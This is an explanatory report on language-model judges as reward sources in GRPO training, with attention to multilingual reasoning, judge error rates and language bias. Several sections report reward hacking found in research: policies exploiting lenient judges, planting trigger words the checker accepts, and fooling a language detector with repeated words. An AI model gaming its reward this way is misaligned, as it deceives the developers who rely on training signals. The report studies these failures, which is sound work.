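# Language models as judges in reinforcement learning, and how reliable they are for reasoning in many languages

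## How a judge's verdict becomes a training reward

Reinforcement learning trains a language model by having it attempt a task many times, scoring the attempts, and adjusting the model so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. Researchers call the model being trained the policy and the score the reward. For a sum or a piece of code, a short program can compute the reward. For many other tasks, developers use a second language model, the judge, which reads the policy's answer and returns a verdict. The terms "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model), "generative reward model" and "model-based verifier" mean the same thing for the purposes of this report.

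Most of the evidence that judges grade well comes from English, but policies also answer people in languages such as Swahili, Korean and Thai, so a judge may have to grade reasoning in a language it handles poorly. A wrong verdict used as a training reward changes the model, whereas in a benchmark it only makes a score less accurate.

### One question, eight answers

Here is a question from a Swahili school book: *Juma ana mayai 12. Anauza mayai 5 kwa shilingi 300 kila moja. Anapata shilingi ngapi?* (Juma has 12 eggs. He sells 5 of them at 300 shillings each. How many shillings does he get?) The answer is 1,500, and the 12 is a distraction.

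The policy writes several answers to this one question. They differ because the model picks each next word partly at random. Developers choose the size of the group. The Chinese company DeepSeek used 64 answers per question in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced the training method described here, and 16 in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Think Natively*, trained models to reason in Japanese, Korean, French, Portuguese and Thai with groups of 8. An invented group of eight for the egg question might look like this:

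| Answer | Working | Final line | Verdict | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Swahili, 5 × 300 | 1,500 | accept | 1 | +1.29 |
| B | Swahili, 5 × 300 | *elfu moja na mia tano* (1,500 in words) | accept | 1 | +1.29 |
| C | English, 5 × 300 | 1500 | accept | 1 | +1.29 |
| D | Swahili, 12 × 300 | 3,600 | reject | 0 | −0.77 |
| E | Swahili, (12 − 5) × 300 | 2,100 | reject | 0 | −0.77 |
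| F | Swahili, 5 + 300 | 305 | reject | 0 | −0.77 |
| G | Swahili, breaks off | none | reject | 0 | −0.77 |
| H | English, 12 × 300 | 3600 | reject | 0 | −0.77 |

The last column comes from the training method, group relative policy optimization or GRPO. It ignores how good an answer is in absolute terms and asks only how the answer did against the others in its group. The advantage of answer $i$ is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation:

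$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma}$$

For a group of $G$ answers, $\bar{r}$ is the average reward and $\sigma$ the standard deviation. In the egg example, with $G$ = 8, the average is 3/8, or 0.375, and the standard deviation is 0.484, so an accepted answer gets an advantage of 0.625/0.484 = 1.29 and a rejected one gets −0.375/0.484 = −0.77. When rewards are 1 or 0, the advantage depends only on the verdict and the share $p$ of answers that the judge accepts. An accepted answer gets $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and a rejected one gets $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. If the judge had accepted only one of the eight answers, that answer would have got 2.65, and if it had accepted seven, each of them would have got 0.38. The rarer verdict in a group gives each answer a larger advantage in absolute value, which is one reason why a mistaken one can do harm.

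When all eight answers get the same verdict, the spread is zero and the formula is undefined. In that case, Su, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, set every advantage to zero, so the policy learns nothing from the question in that step. They reason that the question is too easy or too hard for the policy at that moment.

What remains is to change the policy's weights. Write $\rho_i$ for the probability that the updated policy gives to answer $i$, divided by the probability that the old policy gave it. GRPO looks for weights that make the following quantity large:

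$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{KL}$$

When the advantage is positive, a larger $\rho$ raises the total, so training makes answers like A, B and C more probable. It makes answers with a negative advantage less probable. The clip removes any further gain once an answer's probability has moved past a margin $\varepsilon$. The last term penalizes drift from a reference copy of the model. *DeepSeekMath* sets the penalty's strength $\beta$ to 0.04, *DeepSeek-R1* sets it to 0.001, and Zhang and colleagues set it to zero in their runs.

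For reasoning in many languages, the most important detail is that, in the usual version, every word of an answer receives that answer's advantage. The policy learns to write more text like the whole of answer A, without learning that "5 × 300" was the good part. It learns equally to write more text like the whole of answer C, including the English. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a variant with a separate reward for each reasoning step, but this needs a grader that can tell good steps from bad ones.

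### Why developers use a judge at all

The first model in *DeepSeek-R1* trained for 10,400 steps with 512 answers per step. That is more than five million answers, too many for people to grade. DeepSeek graded them with a program that compared final answers with the known result or ran code against test cases. This is called a rule-based reward, and where it works, it takes few resources and is hard for the model to exploit.

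A program that takes the last number in the text fails on Answer B, because it finds no "1,500" there and may pick up the 300 from the line before. In *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025) measured how much such details affect scores. They ran recent models on MGSM, a set of 250 school maths problems that professional translators put into ten languages, and graded the answers with a widely used script. GPT-5 scored 97.6% in English but only 80.0% in French, partly because French can write two thousand as 2.000, which the script read as 2. A small fix to the script raised the French score by ten points, and correcting faulty questions added another 8.4. Google's Gemma 3 27B scored 45.2% in Bengali, mainly because it wrote its results in Bengali numerals, and 91.2% after the fixes. If the script had supplied the rewards in training, it would have penalized correct answers,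 far more often in some languages than in others.

A better script solved those problems, so they didn't strictly require a judge, but scripts can't check every answer. Su and colleagues found that only 60.3% of mathematics problems from real exams had a single numerical answer that a rule could check. For a mix of college subjects, the figure was 45.4%. In other cases, it is unclear whether an answer should count as an error. *Multilingual Reasoning Gym* (2026), a collection of automatically generated puzzles, describes models that were marked wrong for answering a German question with "green" when the checker expected "grün". That verdict is correct only if the reward is meant to cover language as well as reasoning, and a judge's prompt also has to specify whether language counts.

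DeepSeek did not use learned graders for its reasoning tasks because it had seen them lead to reward hacking, where the policy finds ways to raise its score without doing the task better. Su and colleagues found that rule-based rewards can also fail. In their runs on college subjects, as training data grew from 20,000 to 100,000 questions, the score of a policy with a rule-based reward fell from 26.2% to 16.9%, while the score of a policy with a 7-billion-parameter judge rose from 30.8% to 35.0%. The comparison somewhat favors the judge, because the rule only checked whether the reference text appeared in the answer, and the model that graded the final test had also produced the verdicts used to train the judge.

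The remaining reason concerns the reasoning trace, the steps that a model writes before its final answer. A check on the final number passes any trace that ends in 1,500, even if the steps don't support that answer. In *Beg to Differ*, Ovalle, Ross and colleagues (2025) measured how often reasoning fails to support the stated answer. They took about 65,000 traces in six languages, translated the non-English ones into English, cut off the final answer, and had an evaluator choose the option that the remaining reasoning supported. For the model Qwen2.5-32B, the reasoning didn't support the stated answer in 3.0% of English cases and 13.3% of Korean ones, although the model still got 77% of the Korean questions right. The exact rates may be off, because the evaluator was itself a language model, compared with human consensus on only 24 items, and the translation may have introduced errors. However,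 the gap between English and Korean appeared in all six models.

Even sound traces may differ. *Same Answer, Different Reasons* (2026) compared traces across 21 language pairs and found that, in every pair, models reaching the same answer could omit or reorder steps. So a judge cannot simply check whether a trace matches an English solution word for word.

### Four ways to ask for a verdict

A **reference-based judge** sees the question, the candidate answer and a correct answer. A prompt of the kind that Su and colleagues used, filled in for the egg question, might run:

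> Question: Juma ana mayai 12. Anauza mayai 5 kwa shilingi 300 kila moja. Anapata shilingi ngapi?
> Correct answer: 1500
> Last line of the student's solution: Anapata shilingi elfu moja na mia tano.
> Does the last line give the correct answer? Ignore differences of language and number format. Reply only YES or NO. If you cannot tell, reply NO.

The training program converts YES to 1 and NO to 0. It can also use the probability that the judge assigns to YES, so that an uncertain verdict gives a reward of, say, 0.7. This judge grades answer B correctly. But it receives only the last line, so it has no more information about the trace than a rule does. Answer C gets full marks because the judge is prompted to ignore language.

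Without the correct answer, the judge is **reference-free** and has to work out the 1,500 itself. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) tested OpenAI's GPT-4 on pairs of answers to ten maths questions, showing it each pair in both orders. GPT-4 called a wrong answer correct in 14 of 20 trials. In some cases it could solve the problem when asked separately, but the wrong answer it was shown misled it. When GPT-4 first solved the problem alone and then graded with its own solution as the reference, the failures fell to 3 of 20. Ten questions to a 2023 model are limited evidence, though any judge could plausibly be misled in the same way.

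A **pairwise judge** picks the better of two answers. This suits essays and advice, which are easier to compare than to score. GRPO needs one number per answer, so the comparisons have to be converted into scores, such as the share of comparisons each answer wins. Eight answers make 28 pairs, or 56 judge calls if each pair is judged in both orders. *DeepSeek-R1* used comparisons less directly to reward general helpfulness. A judge compared each pair of answers four times, in random order, and the 66,000 pairs with clear results became training data for a separate scoring model.

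A **rubric** breaks the verdict into a written list of criteria with weights. In the form set out in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the judge answers yes (1) or no (0) for each criterion $k$, and the reward is

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

where $g_k$ is the yes or no and $w_k$ the weight, negative for faults. Suppose the egg question has four criteria: reaches 1,500 shillings (5), multiplies eggs sold by price (3), reasons in Swahili (2), uses a number that the question does not support (−2). Answer A earns 12/12. Answer C loses the two points for Swahili and earns 10/12, or 0.83. Answer D, which is wrong, still earns 4/12 for being in Swahili and inventing nothing. Rubrics can thus tell A from C, at the price of paying something for wrong answers, and the judge now has several chances to err instead of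 one.

*Judging the Judges* (2026) reports that different judges produced noticeably different policies from the same rubric. The choice of judge also affects how much computing power training requires. Zhang and colleagues set aside 16 graphics processors to run their judge, in addition to the 64 that trained the policy. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that a policy trained on science tasks with a 1.7-billion-parameter judge reached a rubric score of 0.643. With an 8-billion-parameter judge, the policy scored 0.594 and the judge took over ten times as much grading time.

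### What multilingual reasoning asks of the policy

An answer to the egg question should reach 1,500 through steps that really lead there, and it should be in the target language, the one the policy is supposed to reason and reply in. The language requirement is the most open to dispute, since a user who only wants the number may not care what language the working is in. On the other side, *MET* (2026) argues, in the case of moral reasoning, that people can check a model's reasoning only if they can read it.

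By default, models reason in English. Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026), in *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, examined reasoning traces from several models and found that they were almost all in English, even when the final answer was in the user's language. Most training text for reasoning is in English. Accuracy drops when a developer forces a model to reason in another language, and *Investigating the Role of Reasoning-Language Alignment in Monolingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) notes that this happens even when that language matches the question. A model that is free to reason in any language may still fail to answer in the requested one. In tests described in *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), a small reasoning model with this freedom often failed to do so, and Swahili was among the languages most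 affected.

Reinforcement learning strengthens the drift into English, as the egg table shows. If English attempts succeed more often than Swahili ones, they get more positive advantages, every English word in them becomes more probable, and the next group contains more English. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) tracked this in small models trained with GRPO on translated maths problems. In a Ukrainian run with Llama-3.2-3B, the share of Ukrainian words in the output fell from about 83% to 0.3%, while accuracy rose by 17 points to 70.9%. The same model kept to the language of the problems in its Chinese and Japanese runs. Harder problems increased the switching. A Qwen model trained on easy Korean problems wrote 94% Korean words, but only 14.5% when harder problems were added to the training set. A program, not a judge, checked the answers in these runs, so rewarding correctness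 alone was enough to make the models switch languages.

The common remedy is a language-consistency reward, which gives the model extra reward for staying in the target language. *DeepSeek-R1* based this reward on the proportion of target-language words in the trace, which slightly reduced performance. Zhang and colleagues were stricter and gave −1 to any response in which an automatic detector found another language. When they removed that penalty from the 1.5-billion-parameter model's training, the share of responses that stayed in the target language fell from 99% to 0% across its five training languages, while its average accuracy in them rose from 35.6% to 50.2%.

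This also affects the judge. Its verdicts may be quite good when the policy has switched to English, but they become harder to trust when the language reward works and the policy writes its reasoning traces in Swahili.

### Early history

Training on a model's verdicts began with judgments about harmful content. *Constitutional AI*, published by the AI company Anthropic in December 2022, replaced human labels for such content with feedback from a model guided by a short list of written principles. In 2023, a study by Zheng and colleagues made the judge a standard tool for testing chatbots. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions in English, GPT-4 agreed with human graders 85% of the time when ties were left out, while the humans agreed with one another 81% of the time. Zheng and colleagues also identified three biases that have continued to affect judges: a preference for answers in certain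 positions in the prompt, for longer answers, and possibly for the judge's own writing. From 2025, judges also served as verifiers for reasoning, as in the work of Su and colleagues. Testing in other languages lagged. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of computational linguistics papers, found 650 that mentioned such judges but only 33 that used them with a focus on multilingual settings or low-resource languages, which have little text for training models.

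### Measuring a judge's errors

Researchers measure a judge by comparing its verdicts with a gold standard, a label they trust more, such as a human grade. For a judge that accepts or rejects answers, the true-positive rate is the share of correct answers it accepts, and the false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers it accepts. GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials, a false-positive rate of 70%.

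Suppose human graders have marked 100 Swahili answers, 60 right and 40 wrong. The judge accepts 54 of the right ones and 10 of the wrong ones. Its true-positive rate is 54/60, or 90%, and its false-positive rate 10/40, or 25%. Judge and humans agree on 54 + 30 = 84 answers. Some of that agreement would occur by luck, and Cohen's kappa takes it out:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, 0.84, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the judge and the humans graded at random but kept their own acceptance rates. Those rates are 64% for the judge and 60% for the humans, so $p_e$ = 0.64 × 0.60 + 0.36 × 0.40 = 0.528, and kappa is 0.312/0.472, or 0.66. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

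Correcting for chance can lower an agreement score considerably. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 and humans agreed 85% of the time when ties were excluded. Two graders choosing at random between two answers would agree half the time, so the chance-corrected score is 0.70. With ties counted, GPT-4 and the humans agreed 66% of the time, and chance agreement is 33%, so the corrected score is about 0.49. Humans agreed with each other slightly less often in both cases.

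Comparing kappa across languages can be misleading. Suppose the same judge, which accepts 90% of right answers and 25% of wrong ones, grades 100 answers in a language where the policy is weak and only 20 are right. It accepts 18 of the right answers and 20 of the 80 wrong ones. Agreement is 78%, and kappa falls to 0.49, although the judge's error rates haven't changed. A low kappa in Swahili may therefore reflect a weak policy as much as a weak judge, and the two error rates are needed to distinguish them.

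The human labels used as the gold standard can also be unreliable. In the study by Ovalle and colleagues, human annotators agreed well on which answer a trace supported (80% agreement, kappa 0.7) but much less on whether its logic was coherent (kappa 0.39). If a judge disagrees with an annotator about coherence, it is hard to tell which is wrong.

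## What judge errors do to the training update

A judge's false positive rate, its false negative rate and the policy's accuracy together determine how the judge's mistakes affect an average training step. This follows algebraically from the advantage formula if the judge's chance of making a mistake depends only on whether the answer is right or wrong. Real judges often don't meet this condition.

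### From error rates to advantages

Let $p$ now stand for the share of the policy's answers that are correct, $t$ for the judge's true-positive rate and $f$ for its false-positive rate. The share of answers that the judge accepts is then

$$q = pt + (1-p)f$$

(For the egg question, $p$ stood for the accepted share. Every verdict there was correct, so the two were equal.)

In a large group, the average reward is $q$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{q(1-q)}$. A correct answer earns an expected reward of $t$ and a wrong one earns $f$. Subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation gives the expected advantage of each, and the gap between the two is

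$$\frac{t-q}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}} - \frac{f-q}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}} = \frac{t-f}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}$$

Here are two invented cases, one for English and one for a low-resource language in which both the policy and the judge are weaker:

| | English | Low-resource language |
|---|---|---|
| Policy accuracy $p$ | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| True-positive rate $t$ | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| False-positive rate $f$ | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| Share accepted $q$ | 0.59 | 0.43 |
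| Expected advantage of a correct answer | +0.73 | +0.65 |
| Expected advantage of a wrong answer | −1.10 | −0.16 |
| Gap | 1.83 | 0.81 |
| Gap with a perfect judge | 2.04 | 2.50 |
| Share of accepted answers that are correct | 97% | 35% |

The English judge preserves 90% of a perfect judge's gap in average advantage between correct and wrong answers, and the low-resource-language judge preserves 32%. In the low-resource language, nearly two thirds of the answers that training reinforces are wrong, but the policy still improves on average because the judge rejects most wrong answers. Out of 100 answers, 80 are wrong. The judge accepts 28 of these, at an advantage of +1.15 each, and rejects 52, at −0.87 each, for a total of about −13. The advantages of the 20 correct answers total +13.

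Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) derived the same gap, $t - f$, in *Rate or Fate?* and call it by its name in statistics, Youden's index, or $J$. When $J$ is positive, the average update favors correct answers. When it is zero, the judge accepts right and wrong answers equally often and the policy drifts. When it is negative, the policy gets worse.

Two judges with the same $J$ can still affect training differently. Suppose a strict judge accepts 35% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones, while a lenient judge accepts 95% and 65%. Both have a $J$ of 0.3. If the policy gets 20% of its answers right, the strict judge gives a gap of 0.96 and the lenient one 0.66. If the policy gets 80% right, the two figures swap. A strict judge is therefore the better choice where the policy is weak, as it usually is in low-resource languages. Rad and colleagues' coding experiments are consistent with this.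 *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, lists their scores at a $J$ of 0.3 as 16.0 when most errors were wrongful rejections and 14.6 when most were wrongful acceptances, compared with 20.8 for clean rewards.

### Why hard questions magnify false acceptances

As in the egg example, an accepted answer's advantage, $\sqrt{(1-q)/q}$, grows as acceptances become rarer. Mroueh (2025) noted in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that this weighting strongly reinforces rare successes. A wrong answer that the judge accepts by mistake gets the same advantage as a correct one, so it is also strongly reinforced when acceptances are rare.

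When the policy answers a question correctly only 5% of the time, the English judge from the table accepts 9.5% of its answers, and half of those are wrong. In a large group, each accepted answer has an advantage of 3.1, compared with 0.83 on the easier question. In a group of eight, the advantage cannot exceed 2.65, its value when only one answer is accepted.

If the policy cannot solve a question, a perfect judge rejects all eight answers and the group contributes nothing to the update. A judge with a false-positive rate of 5% accepts at least one of the eight in 34% of such groups, and everything the policy learns from those groups comes from a mistake. With a false-positive rate of 35%, this happens in 97% of groups, although each false acceptance then has less effect because the group usually contains several. The same question is often harder for a policy in Swahili than in English,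 so more of its Swahili training is on questions it cannot solve.

*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) measured the effect in training runs with groups of eight answers. Early in training, judges that were easy to fool accepted 19% to 23% of answers to hard questions and 61% to 67% of answers to easy ones. An accepted answer therefore had an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0 on hard questions and 0.7 to 0.8 on easy ones. The policies learned to exploit the judge only on the hard questions.

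Part of the magnification comes from dividing by the group's spread. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposed a variant called Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right") that omits the division. Without it, a lone accepted answer among eight has an advantage of 0.875, compared with 0.5 for an accepted answer in an evenly split group, so the ratio between them falls from 2.6 to 1.75. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, add that, for right-or-wrong rewards, the group's spread equals the size of its training update. An evenly split group therefore moves the policy more than a group with one acceptance does (0.50 against 0.33). But when only one answer is accepted, it receives all of the reinforcement, so a single wrong verdict can misdirect all of it.

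The opposite mistake, rejecting a correct answer, has a larger effect on easy questions. If the judge accepts seven answers and wrongly rejects an eighth, the eighth gets an advantage of −2.6. If the seven are in English and the eighth is in Swahili, the update pushes the policy away from Swahili.

### Which language biases cancel

Suppose a judge scores answers from 0 to 10 and gives every Thai answer one point less than it would give the same answer in English. If all eight answers in a group are in Thai, the group's average also drops by one point and the spread stays the same, so the bias doesn't change any answer's advantage. If the judge instead squeezes its scale and gives Thai answers only scores between 4 and 6, GRPO stretches the differences out again when it divides by the spread, except where rounding has given different answers the same score.

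The cancellation fails when a group contains both languages, as it does whenever the policy sometimes answers a Thai question in English. In this invented group of eight, correct answers deserve 8 points and wrong ones 4:

| Answers | Fair score | Fair advantage | Score with Thai penalty | Resulting advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 Thai, correct | 8 | +1.00 | 7 | +0.73 |
| 2 Thai, wrong | 4 | −1.00 | 3 | −1.21 |
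| 2 English, correct | 8 | +1.00 | 8 | +1.21 |
| 2 English, wrong | 4 | −1.00 | 4 | −0.73 |

The Thai answers now average −0.24 and the English ones +0.24, although the two sets are equally good. The policy still learns to prefer correct answers, but it also learns to answer in English.

This incentive becomes stronger once the policy reliably answers the question correctly. If all eight answers are correct, the four Thai ones score 7, the four English ones score 8, and the spread shrinks to 0.5. The advantages are then −1 for Thai and +1 for English. A penalty of a tenth of a point would produce the same advantages, because dividing by the spread cancels out the size of the penalty. With a fair judge, the eight scores would be equal and the policy would learn nothing from the group. So even a small language preference, of the kind that tests on translated answers can detect, may matter a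 great deal late in training.

A language-consistency reward can counteract this. A bonus of more than one point for writing in Thai ranks the Thai answers above those in the other language, and once all the answers are in Thai, the judge's penalty cancels out again.

A policy may stop using Thai even if the judge has no language preference. In the mathematical model of Rad and colleagues, a question can have several correct ways of answering, and training gradually concentrates nearly all the probability on the one that was most common at the start. They did not apply the model to languages, but if a Thai solution and an English solution count as two correct ways of answering, it implies that the one more common at the start will almost entirely replace the other.

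Other training methods cancel less of the judge's error than GRPO does. Dr. GRPO subtracts the group's average score but doesn't divide by the spread. RLOO does the same, and *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that the two methods are equivalent up to a constant factor. Both still cancel a fixed penalty on Thai answers, but if the judge squeezes Thai scores into a narrower range, the policy learns less from Thai questions. GRPO has the same weakness when the judge's score is added to other rewards, because it then divides by the spread of the total. A squeezed judge score has little effect on that total compared with, for example, a language bonus.

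Many reinforcement learning systems normalize rewards across a whole batch of questions instead of within each group of answers to the same question. If Thai and English questions share one average, a judge's fixed penalty on Thai answers puts most of them below it. That penalty would cancel out within a group, but here it affects the training update. PPO, an older method, compares each reward with a prediction from a separate model. That model can learn to predict lower scores for Thai questions, but until it does, the penalty still affects the update.

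Judge bias also fails to cancel, even in GRPO, when a pass mark converts scores to accept or reject. If the pass mark is 7, a judge that takes one point off Thai answers will reject a correct answer that should have scored 7. This lowers the true-positive rate in Thai.

### When a judge's preferences go in circles

A pairwise judge may prefer answer A to B, B to C, and C to A. No set of scores can represent these verdicts, since A's score would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's. Sutawika, Swamy and colleagues (2026), in *Gained In Translation*, found such cycles in the judge they used to train a model to reason in 18 languages. The cycles became more likely as the judge compared more answers. Instead of fitting a scoring model to the verdicts, they rewarded each answer with its average win rate against the other answers in its group:

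$$r_i = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i} P(i \succ j)$$

$P(i \succ j)$ is 1 if answer $i$ beats answer $j$ in both orders of presentation, 0 if it loses in both, and 0.5 if the winner depends on the order.

In the cycle of three, each answer wins one of its two comparisons and scores 0.5, so the contradiction has no effect on the policy. If a fourth answer, D, loses to the other three, then A, B and C each win two of three comparisons and D wins none. GRPO gives A, B and C an advantage of +0.58 and D an advantage of −1.73. The policy learns to avoid D, which is the only point on which the verdicts are consistent. Sutawika and colleagues cite a 2024 proof by Swamy and others that this approach is robust to cyclic preferences.

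Win rates depend on which other answers are in the group. If the policy writes B twice, the group is A, B, B, C. A now beats two of its three opponents and gets 0.67, each B gets 0.5, and C gets 0.33. The judge's preferences haven't changed, but A now scores highest because the answer it beats appears twice.

Win rates also preserve any consistent bias. Suppose a judge always prefers English answers to Thai ones and chooses at random between answers in the same language. In a group with four answers in each language, an English answer wins 79% of its comparisons on average and a Thai answer wins 21%.

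### Why an accurate judge can be a poor teacher

In the hypothetical low-resource case, the judge is right about 67% of answers. A judge that rejected every answer would be right about 80%, because 80% of the answers are wrong, but its $J$ would be zero and the policy would learn nothing from it.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves a more general result for models that give numerical scores. It defines accuracy as the share of answer pairs that the scoring model ranks in the right order. Training speed also depends on reward variance, which measures how far apart the model scores the answers that the policy is likely to write. As this variance falls, the time needed to raise the policy's average reward by a given amount grows at least in proportion to the inverse cube root of the variance. A scoring model that ranks every pair correctly but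 gives nearly identical scores can therefore make training arbitrarily slow.

In their main experiment, the researchers trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy with several scoring models and used a stronger scoring model as the gold standard. One scoring model ranked every pair correctly, but the researchers had compressed its scores to a variance of 0.11. The policy improved more slowly with this model than with models that ranked only 59% to 66% of the policy's answer pairs correctly but had variances of 0.31 to 0.63. After one pass through the data, the policy's improvement correlated at 0.83 with variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation with improvement, at 0.94. Accuracy mattered more in longer training, when policies with less accurate scoring models stopped improving sooner and sometimes got worse.

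These runs used RLOO, which does not divide by the spread. GRPO does, so it should suffer less from compressed scores.

Razin and colleagues also found that the best scoring model depended on the policy being trained, and that a scoring model's accuracy on other models' answers could be misleading. One scoring model ranked 76% of pairs correctly in a standard dataset but only 59% of pairs written by the policy itself. Similarly, a judge that does well on polished English answers may fail to tell apart the clumsier Swahili answers of the policy it is used to train.

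Large differences in accuracy between judges still help predict whether training will improve a policy. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which judges that were at most 81% accurate made a policy worse than it was at the start, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it.

### When errors slow learning and when they redirect it

Rad and colleagues summarize their theory as "rate, not fate": as long as $J$ is positive, errors change how fast the policy learns but not where it ends up. By their estimate, a judge with a $J$ of 0.5 needs about twice as many training steps as a perfect one. This conclusion depends on several assumptions:

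- Errors are random, meaning that the chance of a wrong verdict depends only on whether the answer is correct.
- $J$ stays positive throughout training.
- The policy produces a correct answer at least occasionally, so that there is something to reinforce.
- Training continues for long enough, in small steps, and without a penalty for drifting from the original model.

The last assumption often fails in practice. With a drift penalty, the policy settles at an accuracy that depends on $J$, so longer training may not close the gap. Gupta and Joshi report that random errors lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points in a study with such a penalty and a fixed number of steps. In another study, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on a mathematics test when the rewards for 40% of the questions were reversed, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were reversed, which the theory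 does not predict. The evidence is also narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a policy used a Qwen model.

Systematic errors, which depend on some feature of the answer, are more dangerous. Suppose that in the low-resource case, 10 of the 80 wrong answers end with a confident phrase, and the judge accepts every answer that contains it. If the judge accepts 18 of the other 70, its overall false-positive rate is still 35% and its $J$ is still 0.4. But a wrong answer with the phrase has an expected advantage of +1.15, while a correct answer has +0.65, so training reinforces the phrase more strongly than correct reasoning. In general, a type of answer becomes more common if the judge accepts it at a higher rate than the group average.

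As the phrase spreads, the false-positive rate rises and $J$ falls, so a value of $J$ measured before training no longer applies. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained a small policy on school mathematics with a judge that saw no reference answers. The judge accepted 27% of wrong answers at the start and 86% after 100 to 150 steps, while the policy's accuracy on new problems fell from 33% to 25%.

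In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random and systematic errors by training two models on sums with decimals and planting errors in the program that checked the answers. Moderate random errors delayed learning but barely changed the final result. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the policy improved and then stalled, at 64.3% by Gupta and Joshi's account, compared with 85.6% with a clean checker. When the accepted word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%, because the policy learned to write text that looked like computer code, with an invented result at the end. "Certainly" did less damage because a policy can include it and still do the sum correctly. Neither the initial error rates nor $J$ predicted these differences.

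In one test directly relevant to multilingual training, the checker rejected every correct answer written in English, so at first it rejected nearly everything. The Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic. The other model, OLMo, kept using English and got past the automatic language detector by inserting repeated words. The error was extreme and artificial, but it shows how a judge that misses correct Swahili answers could produce a policy that stops using Swahili while its accuracy rises, a problem that a test of accuracy alone would not reveal.

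Averages can also hide such errors. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied programming tests that accepted some faulty code but still had a positive $J$. As the theory predicts, the share of false acceptances did not grow overall. But close to half of the undeserved reward went to code with real bugs, concentrated on particular tasks. Languages could differ in the same way. If a judge has a $J$ of 0.9 in nine languages and −0.05 in a tenth, its average $J$ is about 0.8, but the average update in the tenth language makes the policy worse.

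## Tests that show a judge the same answer in different languages

The simplest way to test whether language affects a judge is to translate a question and its answer, then ask the same judge to grade every version. Since only the language changes, the verdict should stay the same. This test requires parallel data, meaning the same questions and answers in several languages, but it doesn't require training a policy.

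The main weakness of these tests is that translation can add or fix a mistake in the answer, in which case the judge is right to change its verdict. The tests also mostly use reference-free judges, which aren't given the correct answer, so the results apply less directly to judges that are.

### Correct answers in 25 languages

In *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Fu and Liu (2025) tested five judges on reading comprehension, school maths, translation, summarization and dialogue, in 25 languages altogether. Each judge saw one question and one answer at a time and decided whether the answer was correct or, in separate runs, graded it from 1 to 5. The instructions were in English and named the language of the answer. Every answer came from the dataset's answer key, so a perfect judge would have accepted them all. The study used no wrong answers because ones that match across languages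 are hard to obtain.

Fu and Liu measured consistency with Fleiss' kappa, which extends Cohen's kappa to more than two raters. They treated each language as a rater. They report an average kappa of about 0.3 and conclude that language models are not yet reliable judges across languages. The accept-or-reject kappas in their results average 0.24 over all five judges, and 0.34 for GPT-4o alone. For maths they used MGSM, the 250 translated school problems, with these results:

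| Judge | Correct maths answers accepted | Kappa across languages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.0% | 0.24 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 75.9% | 0.26 |
| GPT-3.5 | 74.5% | 0.19 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 64.3% | 0.10 |
| Aya-Expanse-32B | 56.3% | 0.19 |

Some of the rejections may have been right, since Peter and colleagues later found faulty questions in MGSM. But faulty questions can't explain why Aya-Expanse rejected nearly three times as many answers as GPT-4o.

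Verdicts in European languages agreed most with those in English. On reading comprehension, the kappas between English and Spanish or German ranged from 0.30 to 0.61. On maths, Llama's kappa between English and Telugu was 0.002, so its verdicts on the same answers in the two languages agreed about as often as they would by chance.

Fu and Liu then tested what makes a judge more consistent. When they asked GPT-4o to explain its grades, kappa rose in all four comparisons, from 0.25 to 0.32 on reading comprehension but by no more than 0.02 in the other three. They did not test this on maths. Giving GPT-4o a more detailed rubric sometimes made it less consistent. Among versions of Qwen-2.5 with 7 to 72 billion parameters, larger ones were not reliably more consistent, and on translation the 14-billion version did better than the largest.

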